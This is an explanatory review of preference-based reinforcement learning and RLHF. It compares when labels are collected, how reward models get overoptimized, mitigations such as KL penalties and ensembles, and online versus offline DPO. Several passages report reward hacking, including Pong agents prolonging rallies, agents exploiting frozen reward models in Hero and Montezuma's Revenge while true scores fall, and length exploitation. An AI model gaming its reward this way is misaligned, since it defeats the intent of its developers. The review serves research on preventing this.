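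This improvement eventually stops. Hejna and colleagues warn that a supervised method like theirs easily overfits its training data. They report each method's results at the peak of its averaged learning curve, which assumes that a developer can stop training before performance declines. After the last label, a direct method will probably improve for a while, level off and possibly get worse. A growing dataset should delay the decline, though neither paper measures by how much.

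The argument becomes much stronger once the policy fits the labels. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which the labeller has compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two. If the third action is the best, further training on the same labels does not favour it. To learn that it is better, a direct method must both try the third action and ask the labeller about it, since more questions about the first two would only refine their ratio.

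The example also shows that a policy trained on fixed labels can drift towards actions that nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues counter this risk by giving the less preferred segment a smaller weight in the loss, so that keeping the recorded actions likely lowers the loss. They adapted this from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), which trained a policy to stay closer to the actions in preferred segments than to those in rejected ones. Online PPL turns this weighting off. If its policy drifts towards the third action, the next rollouts will contain that action and the labeller can judge it. Continuous asking has this advantage only if the behaviour compared is also recent.

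A method with a separate reward model has the same ceiling. A policy trained to the end against a frozen reward model is the best policy for that model, and it cannot correct the model's errors. Labels on the first two actions do not determine the value of the third here either, so the model's score for it is a guess.

The two kinds of method differ in how much the policy can learn before it reaches the ceiling. After the last query, a PEBBLE agent still gets scores for new movements, whereas an online PPL agent's new experience never enters the loss. The argument for continuing to ask is therefore strong for a direct method. It is weaker for a method with a reward model, as long as the model scores the new behaviour correctly.

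This difference is smaller for direct methods that train a preference predictor. An and colleagues trained one on 100 to 500 human answers. It takes two whole segments and predicts which one a person would prefer, without giving any step a reward. The predictor then labels pairs from a much larger unlabelled dataset, and the policy trains on those pairs. Hejna and colleagues used a similar predictor when they had only 100 or 500 human preferences. Both groups applied it to existing data, but it could also label pairs from new rollouts. A direct method would then keep learning from new behaviour without new queries, and it would depend on a frozen predictor much as PEBBLE depends on a frozen reward model.

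A fixed dataset may also be poor from the start, whatever the method. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies the search for the best policy when the initial preferences may be biased or come from an unreliable rater, and combines these preferences with online exploration. New answers can then correct old ones as well as cover new behaviour. This supports collecting some labels after the first batch, but it does not show that collection must continue until training ends.

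### The comparison with PEBBLE

Cho and colleagues ran online PPL and PEBBLE with equal query budgets on five MetaWorld tasks: Button Press, Door Open, Drawer Open, Plate Slide and Sweep Into. PPL's average success rate was comparable to PEBBLE's, even though PPL started from scratch, without the unsupervised exploration phase that PEBBLE begins with. PPL also used 8.8% as many parameters as PEBBLE, because it trains one policy network and doesn't need a critic or a reward model.

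This is good evidence that a direct method can learn these tasks from scratch while the labels arrive. PPL also uses less memory, since one small network replaces several, but it needed as many queries as PEBBLE.

The comparison shows little about the effect of the query schedule. PPL asked continuously and matched PEBBLE's success rates, but PEBBLE probably also asked throughout the run on at least two of the tasks. The algorithms also differ in their pretraining, their use of a reward model and their choice of queries. The equal success rates could mean that continuous labels made up for PPL's lack of a reward model and exploration phase, or that the steady supply of labels mattered little and PPL's performance came mostly from its loss.

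The labels may have differed too. Cho and colleagues ran PEBBLE using the B-Pref code, which comes with a simulated labeller that compares the rewards earned in two segments. If they left it unchanged, PEBBLE's labels depended only on those rewards, while PPL's also depended on how well placed the robot was at the end of each segment. On tasks where most reward comes at completion, labels like PPL's give more information about unfinished attempts, so PPL would have received more information from the same number of queries.

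A second experiment varied the number of queries, and more queries generally gave better results. Every run used the continuous schedule, so runs with more queries had more labels both early and late in training. The improvement could have come from either, so the result is consistent with labels being useful throughout training but doesn't establish it.

Cho and colleagues did not test PPL with preferences collected only early in training. If performance levelled off in that run but kept improving in the continuous one, the result would directly support the claim, at least for PPL. This outcome is likely because PPL learns nothing from unlabelled behaviour, but it would not show that a method with a reward model stalls in the same way.

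Collecting labels throughout training still improves a policy only by the labeller's standard. In the experiments on fixed datasets, PPL earned the highest return on Door Open but had a relatively low success rate. Cho and colleagues attribute this to an imprecise reward function that a policy can exploit. Their simulated labeller derives its answers from a critic trained on that kind of reward, so more queries could teach the policy to exploit it further.

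Cho and colleagues report that learning online was "quite sensitive to the sampling of queries" and call for a more refined analysis. Online PPL fixes several sampling choices at once, including the window of 25 policies and the ranking by regret, so a different window might change the result as much as a different schedule would. The window may also suit a simulated labeller better than a person, who could struggle to see any difference between two policies a few thousand steps apart.

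Later work has adopted the loss more than the query schedule. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to the reasoning steps of language models, arguing that people judge an unfinished argument by where they expect it to lead. They use preferences collected beforehand and credit PPL with stable learning from mixed datasets rather than with sustained improvement online. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning and also uses a fixed dataset. Asghari and colleagues found that methods without a reward model were uncompetitive in their experiments on Google's Gemma language models, even when labels were collected throughout training.

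## What happens when the policy moves beyond the labels

A frozen reward model helps a policy only while the model's scores for new behaviour are roughly right. Training makes those scores less reliable because it moves the policy away from the behaviour that people compared and towards behaviour that the model scores too high.

### Why the scores become unreliable

Suppose a labeller compares 1,000 pairs of clips from a robot that is just learning to walk. The robot shuffles slowly, and the clip with faster legs is nearly always better. A reward model can fit these labels well by giving more reward for faster legs. But none of the labelled clips show the robot moving its legs four times as fast, when it starts to thrash and fall.

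The policy then trains against this reward model and moves its legs faster, since that earns reward. Before long, most of its movements are faster than anything in the clips. The model now has to score behaviour that differs from the behaviour it was fitted on, which is called distribution shift. In many uses of machine learning the shift comes from outside, as when a hospital replaces its scanners, but with a reward model, policy training causes it. Kaufmann and colleagues list the ability to adjust to this shift as one advantage of learning a reward from people while the agent trains.

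Policy training also selects for errors, because the policy avoids good movements that the model scores too low and repeats bad ones that it scores too high. Suppose 100 movements are equally good, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The movement with the highest score is then scored about 2.5 too high on average, or 3.2 too high with 1,000 movements. The model's scores can therefore be right on average but far too high for the behaviour that the policy settles on.

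Such errors do not have to make the policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, each extra point of score brings on average

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

points of true reward. With equal variances, the policy gets half the improvement that the score suggests. It still gets something, though, so noise of this kind can explain a disappointing result but not a decline.

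True quality falls only if the link between score and quality breaks down outside the labelled range, as it does for the thrashing robot. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, even beyond the point where it helps. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

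Overoptimization means training against a learned reward until its score rises while true quality falls. Reward hacking is when an agent finds a specific loophole that lets it earn a high score without doing the task. How soon either happens depends on how far the policy moves beyond the labels and how well the reward model generalises. PEBBLE's Walker runs show that neither has to happen in a favourable task.

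### Asking only at the start

Christiano and colleagues designed a method that collects preference labels throughout training, and they tested what happens without the later labels. The method trains the policy, collects preferences and fits the reward model in parallel, so labels on new behaviour can correct the reward model while the policy is still learning.

The label rate declines as training goes on. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the labels compare segments from an untrained policy, and the rate after T steps is then proportional to

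2,000,000 ÷ (T + 2,000,000)

For Atari video games, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons come from the untrained policy, and the constant in the formula is five million instead of two million. The rate falls to half its initial value by step five million and to one eleventh by the end of the run, at 50 million steps. By this formula, about half of the remaining 5,000 labels arrive in the first 12 million steps and about a quarter in the second half of the run. The method is therefore partly front-loaded, but it collects labels throughout training.

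In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would keep enough weight once the total became large. By the end of a full run, the model was no longer training on any label from the untrained policy, whereas Online PPL keeps every label.

With this arrangement, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, while in Breakout and Space Invaders they improved but did not reach that level.

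Timing can matter even within a continuous schedule. When people labelled the Hopper robot's behaviour, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, and Christiano and colleagues attribute the robot's irregular progress to this. They also suspect that uneven labelling hurt some Atari runs, because a burst of labels covers only what the agent is doing at the time.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. In one version, they collected labels only at the beginning of training. The robots still had 700 simulated labels, and the Atari agents had 5,000 instead of 5,500. They averaged results over five runs for each robot task and three for most games.

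"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" highlights the poor performance of agents whose reward model was trained only on labels collected at the start. As the policy changes, it reaches different situations, and the early reward model captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

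The likely reason is that an untrained Pong player loses almost every rally. Its clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones, so a reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad but not that winning a point is good. An agent that returns the ball forever gets a high reward from such a model, even though the model may have been accurate about every situation the labeller judged.

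Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback generally has to be intertwined with reinforcement learning rather than "provided statically". Their experiment is strong evidence against asking for all the preferences at the start in these tasks, because the learning algorithm and the type of reward model stayed the same and the budget hardly changed. It is also the closest so far to a direct test of the claim about continuous querying.

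Still, the experiment does not isolate timing, because moving the queries to the start also changed what the labeller compared. For the Atari games at least, Christiano and colleagues describe the early labels as pretraining labels, which suggests that they were all based on an untrained policy's behaviour. The agents may have failed because the labels were old or because they covered only incompetent play. A designer could stop querying much later and still have a front-loaded schedule. On Walker, for example, PEBBLE's labeller also judges movements that are much better than an untrained robot's.

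The results are also shown only as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so the size of the effect can't be estimated reliably. And these reward models were small networks that started from random weights, unlike reward models built from pretrained language models.

### A finished reward model and a new agent

A reward model can fail even when its labels cover skilled play. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the earlier method to nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The agents first imitated three to nine recorded episodes of an expert's play. This mattered most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent exploring at random rarely reaches anything worth comparing.

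The full schedule had 6,800 labels. The researchers collected 500 from the initial policy and the other 6,300 at a declining rate over 50 million steps of training. Training ran in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. The reward model stayed fixed during each round, and after it the researchers refitted the model to the growing set of labels. In most experiments, a program supplied the labels according to the game's true score.

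Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent seemed to have an advantage because it could use a finished reward model from its first step, whereas the original agent had started with a poor one that kept changing.

The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing labels in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues plotted one run of each of these three games, and in each run the reward model's score rose during training while the true game score plummeted.

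The method could otherwise play these games. With continuing labels and some automatic comparisons that favoured the expert's clips, agents averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. The Private Eye average was higher than the 42,500 points of an agent trained on the true reward.

The researchers attribute this to loopholes that the new agents found and nobody could close. While labels keep arriving, a loophole lasts only until the agent uses it often enough for clips of it to reach the labeller. The next refit of the reward model then lowers the score for that behaviour. In runs where labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw true scores drop temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. They found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

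Three things made loopholes more likely. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are rare, so many pairs of clips contain no points and are labeled as ties. Preferences also contain little information about the size of a reward, because 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. Finally, the learned rewards were often slightly mistimed. For example, if the reward model gives reward just before the agent picks up a key, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

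Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true reward while a successful agent played. The two agreed reasonably well in most games, particularly when summed over 1,000 steps, but new agents still exploited the reward models in three games. A reward model can be accurate on one policy's behaviour and inaccurate on another's, so testing it on the behaviour that the labels came from gives only weak assurance that it will remain accurate during further training.

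This experiment answers one objection to the Pong result, because its labels covered an agent's progress all the way to skilled play. It is open to another, because a new agent takes its own path through the game. In an ordinary front-loaded run, the same policy continues from where the labels stopped and may stay closer to what people judged. The six games without a collapse show that a frozen model can be good enough. Both experiments are early evidence from small networks, with few runs per game. They show that frozen reward models can fail badly, but not how often they do.

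### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in language models, where they could control the size of the reward model and the number of labels. Measuring it with people would have required a great many answers, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the labeller and treated its score as the true reward. This model compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on its choices. They created 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.

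They then trained policies against these smaller models without collecting more labels. For reinforcement learning, the results fit the curve

true reward = d (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and the initial policy's reward counts as zero. The constant α sets how much the policy gains early on, and β sets how quickly the gain shrinks with distance. Gao and colleagues link α to the effect of noise and β mainly to failures outside the labelled range. They found the formula by trying different shapes, not by deriving it, and they note that it probably fails very close to d = 0.

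The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, this gives ln d = 0.7/0.3, so d is about 10.3 and the reward there is βd, or about 3.1. The gain falls to zero where ln d = α/β, which is near d = 28.

| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
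| 28 | 786 | 0 |

By d = 5, less than halfway to the peak, the policy has made 84% of its maximum gain. In these experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time. The curve can therefore serve as a rough picture of a front-loaded run after its last label, in which the policy improves quickly, stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then declines. The reward model's score keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

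Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the reward model gets larger, while α stays nearly constant. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20 and raises it from 3.1 to 5.0.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the labels only slightly better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference to the true reward, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both.

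The labeller was a language model, so the experiment leaves out the mistake people sometimes make of preferring a response that only appears to be what they wanted. A policy can exploit that mistake even if the reward model predicts people's answers perfectly. The labeller also belonged to the same model family as the smaller reward models, so their judgements may have been more alike than those of a person and a reward model. Overoptimization could therefore start earlier with human labels.

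### What later work adds

Avoiding a separate reward model does not prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to direct preference methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the responses in place of true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain. Quality still rises and then falls, which supports the suspicion that a direct method trained on fixed labels will eventually get worse rather than level off.

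Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their account, the gain over the initial policy grows roughly as

√ min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. If K is smaller, the policy stops before it has used what the labels can tell it. If ln M is smaller, moving further brings no more true reward and risks overoptimization.

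In a simple model, every response has an independent, normally distributed quality. M comparisons give the policy information about at most 2M responses, and it can do no better than choose the best of these. The expected maximum quality of n responses grows only as √(2 ln n), so each further increase in quality takes many more labels than the last.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a labeller with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward reached with each reward model. The square-root rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation between models. Over that range, M grows 500-fold but √ln M grows only by a factor of 1.4. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits about as well, so the results support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support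 this exact formula.

The result is a reason to doubt that a larger first batch will postpone the ceiling for long, but it does not directly support continuous querying. In the theory, all the pairs are chosen without any information about response quality, whereas a continuous schedule can use earlier answers to decide what to compare next. Aouad and colleagues list this kind of adaptive collection as future work. In their experiments, they either chose the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses from a fixed model or gave high-scoring responses more weight. The result has yet to be tested with human preferences or by training a policy.

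### Limiting how far the policy moves

A designer who cannot collect more labels can keep the policy close to behaviour that people have already judged, usually with a KL penalty. This subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so a new behaviour is worth adopting only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance but did not raise its true reward at any given distance. The effect was like stopping training early. In the invented example, a well-chosen penalty would hold the policy near d = 10 and a reward of 3.1, and no penalty would raise the reward further. In the experiments, penalised policies also got higher reward-model scores at the same distance with no measurable gain in true reward, which widened the gap between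 the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping achieves the same thing more simply, provided that someone knows when to stop. The stopping point need not be precise. In the example, stopping anywhere between d = 5 and d = 17 keeps more than 80% of the largest possible gain, whereas continuing to d = 28 loses all of it. But the designer needs some independent check, because the reward model's score does not show where the gain peaks. A simulated labeller can provide this check with no extra effort, while people would have to make at least a few fresh judgements, even if nobody uses them for training.

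Aouad and colleagues' rule suggests increasing the allowed KL divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels. The trend is useful, but it doesn't give a safe limit for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than choosing the best of several responses does, both to reach peak performance and to decline from it.

KL penalties and early stopping can both keep a good policy from getting worse, but neither lets it keep improving, so they can't replace later labels when that is the goal.

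### Making the reward model more cautious

Another approach is to improve the reward model's scores so that the policy can safely move further from the labels. Fitting a larger reward model to the same labels does this to some extent, as the fall in β shows. An ensemble of reward models, like PEBBLE's, may also help. Suppose three models score an unfamiliar response 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0. The average is 3.6, but a cautious designer can use the lowest score, because the disagreement suggests that the labels do not determine how good the response is.

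Aouad and colleagues credit ensembles and cautious scoring with reducing overoptimization. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can reveal only errors on which its members disagree. If all three models learned from the same labels to score longer answers higher, they will agree on the mistake. Averaging also did not prevent the agents' failure in the Pong experiment, assuming that Christiano and colleagues kept their usual ensemble of three when they removed the later queries. No member of an ensemble can learn the value of winning points from clips in which nobody wins any.

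Regularisation discourages a model from drawing strong conclusions from few labels. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, apply it to both the reward model and the policy of PEBBLE-style robot learning. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the reward model can always reduce its loss on a consistent label by widening the gap between the two scores. Bai and colleagues therefore soften the labels. Instead of a probability of 1 for the preferred segment, the model has to predict 1 − ε, which fits best when the gap is

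ln((1 − ε) / ε)

For ε = 0.01 the target gap is about 4.6, and for ε = 0.1 it is about 2.2. Gaps wider than the target now increase the loss.

The other part of STAR deals with the critic's estimates of long-run reward. A critic can overestimate the value of an action the agent has never tried, and this error spreads to its estimates for the states that lead to that action. STAR trains an additional, more conservative critic that relies only on actions in the replay buffer, and it pulls the policy towards the actions this critic rates highly.

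Bai and colleagues tested STAR on three walking or running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs each and between 100 and 4,000 simulated labels. On average, STAR reached 94% of the performance of SAC trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN, the next-best method, and 53% for PEBBLE. STAR's relative gain over MRN was about 35%. These gains are large for methods that receive no extra labels. Tests that removed each of STAR's two parts showed that both contribute.

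| Task (labels) | Full STAR | Without softened labels | Without policy regularisation | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (100), total reward | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open (100), success rate | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweep Into (4,000), success rate | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

On Cheetah Run, STAR's critic overestimated the true value by 7%, compared with 25% for MRN and 32% for another method, SURF. The policy learns from the critic, so these overestimates also make the policy worse. Some failures that seem to come from having too few labels may therefore come from learning poorly from the labels available.

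Too much softening hurts, because the model then fails to distinguish segments that really differ. Tasks with few labels did best with a larger ε and tasks with many labels did best with a smaller one, which is consistent with the reward model overfitting less when it has more data. Even with a budget of 4,000, softened labels improved results on Sweep Into by more than 20 percentage points.

The benefit is much smaller on fixed datasets. Bai and colleagues claim an average improvement of 29.7% there, but in their results STAR beat the best competing method by about 5% on maze navigation and 3% on locomotion. On a set of robot-arm tasks, it did about 3% worse than the best competing method. Those tests used real human preferences, whereas the main online tests used a program that never made mistakes.

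Additional labels still help with STAR. On Walker, every method improved as the budget rose from 100 to 1,000 labels. Bai and colleagues did not vary when the labels arrived, so their results show that STAR can make better use of a small budget, but not whether collecting some of the labels later would have helped more.

### Reweighting old labels

A designer can also refit the reward model to the old labels, giving more weight to labels on responses that resemble what the policy writes now. The standard weight for a response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the current policy is ten times as likely to write a response as the old one was, a label on that response counts ten times as much. For a pair of independently sampled responses, the designer multiplies the two ratios.

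This helps when the reward model is too simple to fit every label well. Its errors then shift to behaviour the policy no longer produces, and it becomes more accurate on what the policy does now. A flexible model that already fits all the labels benefits less.

Reweighting also leaves fewer useful labels as the policy moves away from the labelled behaviour. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels have a weight of 10 and the other 950 have a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then about 71. The reward model becomes more relevant to the current policy, but its estimates are about as uncertain as if it had been trained on only 71 labels. If the policy's current behaviour appears in none of the 1,000 pairs, reweighting cannot help, and the designer needs either a new label or a good reason to trust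 the reward model's prediction.

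## New samples compared with new labels

A language model can easily generate new responses throughout training, but each new label takes a person's time or a call to a larger model. Many methods called "online" therefore generate new responses without asking for new labels. Their success is evidence for training on the policy's current responses, not for continuing to query the labeller.

### One prompt, two procedures

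Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy has just written. The score of a response y to a prompt x is

score(y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the fixed reference policy and β is a constant such as 0.1.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates online DPO with a request for places to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other a trip to the countryside. If the countryside response scores 1 and the Notre-Dame response scores 0, the policy gives the countryside response a 0.73 chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula.

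In the first procedure, a frozen reward model ranks the two responses. It was trained on labels for the starting policy's responses, where the more detailed response was usually preferred. The countryside response is more detailed, so the reward model ranks it higher, and the update, with a weight of 0.27, makes it even more likely.

In the second procedure, the labeller reads the same two responses and prefers the Notre-Dame response, because the user asked about Paris. The update now makes that response more likely, with a weight of 0.73.

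Both procedures use new samples, but only the second adds a new label. That label changes the update only if the reward model's prediction was wrong. If the predictions matched the labeller's choices on nine pairs in ten, nine in ten new labels would lead to the same update as the predictions. The tenth could still matter a great deal, because training against a frozen reward model tends to push the policy toward samples that the reward model misjudges.

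Both procedures are called "online". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines online DPO as the version with a reward model, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses the term for a version in which a language model labels the new pairs. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) use "online" only for RLHF that collects new preferences, so they count most existing RLHF as offline. Asghari and colleagues' offline baseline also trains on fresh responses, so their comparison of offline and online RLHF mainly measures the effect of new labels.

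### Fresh samples with the label source held fixed

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested fresh samples without any new labels from the original labeller. They used four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons between chatbots. A model with 11 billion parameters served as the labeller and relabelled every pair.

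The offline policy trained directly on these labels. For the online policy, Tang and colleagues first trained a preference model on the same labels to predict which of two responses the labeller would prefer. They then froze this model and used it to label pairs of responses generated by the current policy. The preference model and both policies each had 770 million parameters. Both policies used IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses' scores instead of always widening it. The 11-billion-parameter labeller then evaluated the trained policies.

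The online policy reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning cannot explain the online policy's advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy. Fresh samples raised the peak but did not prevent overoptimization. Both policies eventually got worse, and the frozen preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the labelled responses.

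Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT. In every run, the same existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response counted as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

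The runs differed in how often the researchers updated the copy of the policy that generates the responses. In offline DPO, the copy remained the starting policy. In online DPO, they refreshed it after every training update, and in semi-online DPO, after every s updates. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

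They trained a separate set of models on mathematics problems, where a program checked each final answer against a recorded solution. The table gives results for both sets of models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test chat responses, here with GPT-4o as the judge, and Math500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval, win rate | Arena-Hard, score | Math500, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
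| Starting model | 32.0% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 39.4% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 61.1% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 58.5% | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 62.8% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| Online GRPO | 59.1% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

On AlpacaEval, offline DPO gained 7.4 percentage points over the starting model and online DPO gained 30.8. With the same reward model throughout, about three quarters of the online gain depended on fresh samples. On Arena-Hard, the share was a little over half. A large gap between online and offline training can therefore appear without new human preferences, so such a gap is not evidence that a developer should keep querying people.

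The mathematics runs don't separate the effect of new samples from the effect of new labels as the chat runs do. The program that checks the responses needs no further help from people, but its judgments stay accurate however far the policy moves, so every new response also gets a new, reliable label.

The chat gains also depend on what the reward model scores highly. Athene-RM-8B gives higher scores to long answers, and responses grew longer in the online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for it. However, the online DPO policy trained only on chat prompts scored 35.0% on Math500, down from 47.4% for the starting model. A policy's scores from a fixed reward model can keep rising while the policy loses abilities that the reward model does not measure.

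### Why fresh samples help without new labels

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap they found. One is that an online policy trains on a wider range of responses. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run, together with its label, and trained an offline policy on the same pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the offline policy did little better than when trained on the original dataset, except on the chatbot comparisons, where it nearly matched the online policy. So for the other datasets, it mattered that the policy trained on each pair at about the time when it would have written that pair.

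Another explanation is that the original responses were too poor to learn from. Tang and colleagues tested this by generating both responses in each pair with a fully trained online policy and having the 11-billion-parameter labeller compare them. Offline training on this dataset improved the starting policy only slightly.

This result matters for continuous collection because the new labels were of little use to a starting policy that rarely wrote similar responses, even though they came from the labeller whose judgement counted and covered better responses than before. Pairs that combined a response from the starting policy with one from an online policy after 800 updates worked better than pairs from two later policies. New labels evidently help most on responses the policy is already likely to write.

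The policies' own ability to rank responses did not explain the gap either. Policies trained offline ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the dataset correctly, while policies trained online did slightly worse than chance but wrote better responses.

Part of the reason may be that the loss depends on the difference between two scores, so a policy can reduce it by making the preferred response less likely, as long as the rejected response becomes less likely still. Tang and colleagues observed this decline in the preferred response's probability in every kind of training, and it was steepest offline. The lost probability may shift to responses that nobody has compared, as in the three-action example of Hejna and colleagues. With online sampling, such responses soon appear in new pairs, and the preference model can give them lower scores. This correction needs no new labels as long as the preference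 model can identify bad responses.

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the preferred response. The gap remained on two of the three datasets. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training, so in this case the range of responses does seem to explain the gap. They also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, and the gap narrowed only slowly as the policies got larger.

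These models are small by current standards, and the labeller was a program. The experiments also don't address a limit of fresh sampling. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training depends on what the policy produces. If a policy never writes a certain kind of answer, neither a reward model nor a person can rate it above others.

### What live labels add

Guo and colleagues collected new labels in every batch. Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three versions of Google's PaLM 2 language model that they used. The largest, PaLM 2-L, chose between the two responses in each new pair. It judged every pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour a response based on its position. Offline DPO trained on human labels from an existing dataset.

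When models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, offline DPO's win rate over the starting model fell sharply at around 3,500 updates. Online DPO overtook it after 4,000 updates and kept improving in a run of about 12,000. Human raters preferred the best online policy's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the best offline policy's in 8%, with ties in the rest. Online DPO also won by 59% to 20% on a helpfulness test and 60% to 4% on a harmlessness test.

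The online version had newer responses, newer labels and a different labeller, and any of these could have produced the difference, even though the learning curve looks like the sustained improvement that Cho and colleagues claim for continuous querying.

The labeller made a large difference. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller labellers and used another model, Gemini Pro, to judge the results. Online DPO won 82% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, 47% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. All three labelled fresh responses throughout training, but only the largest one's labels produced better results than the old human labels. Human raters saw a smaller disadvantage with the smallest labeller, scoring online DPO 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46.

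A weak labeller can still help. On the helpfulness task, online DPO won 59% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-XS labelled the responses of a larger policy, PaLM 2-S, and 89% when PaLM 2-L was the labeller.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* gives another reason to be cautious about gains from a strong labeller. In several published pipelines, GPT-4 judged the responses, while the weaker GPT-3.5 had written the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone, on responses written by GPT-4, worked better than those pipelines. Some of the improvement credited to AI feedback may therefore come from access to a stronger model.

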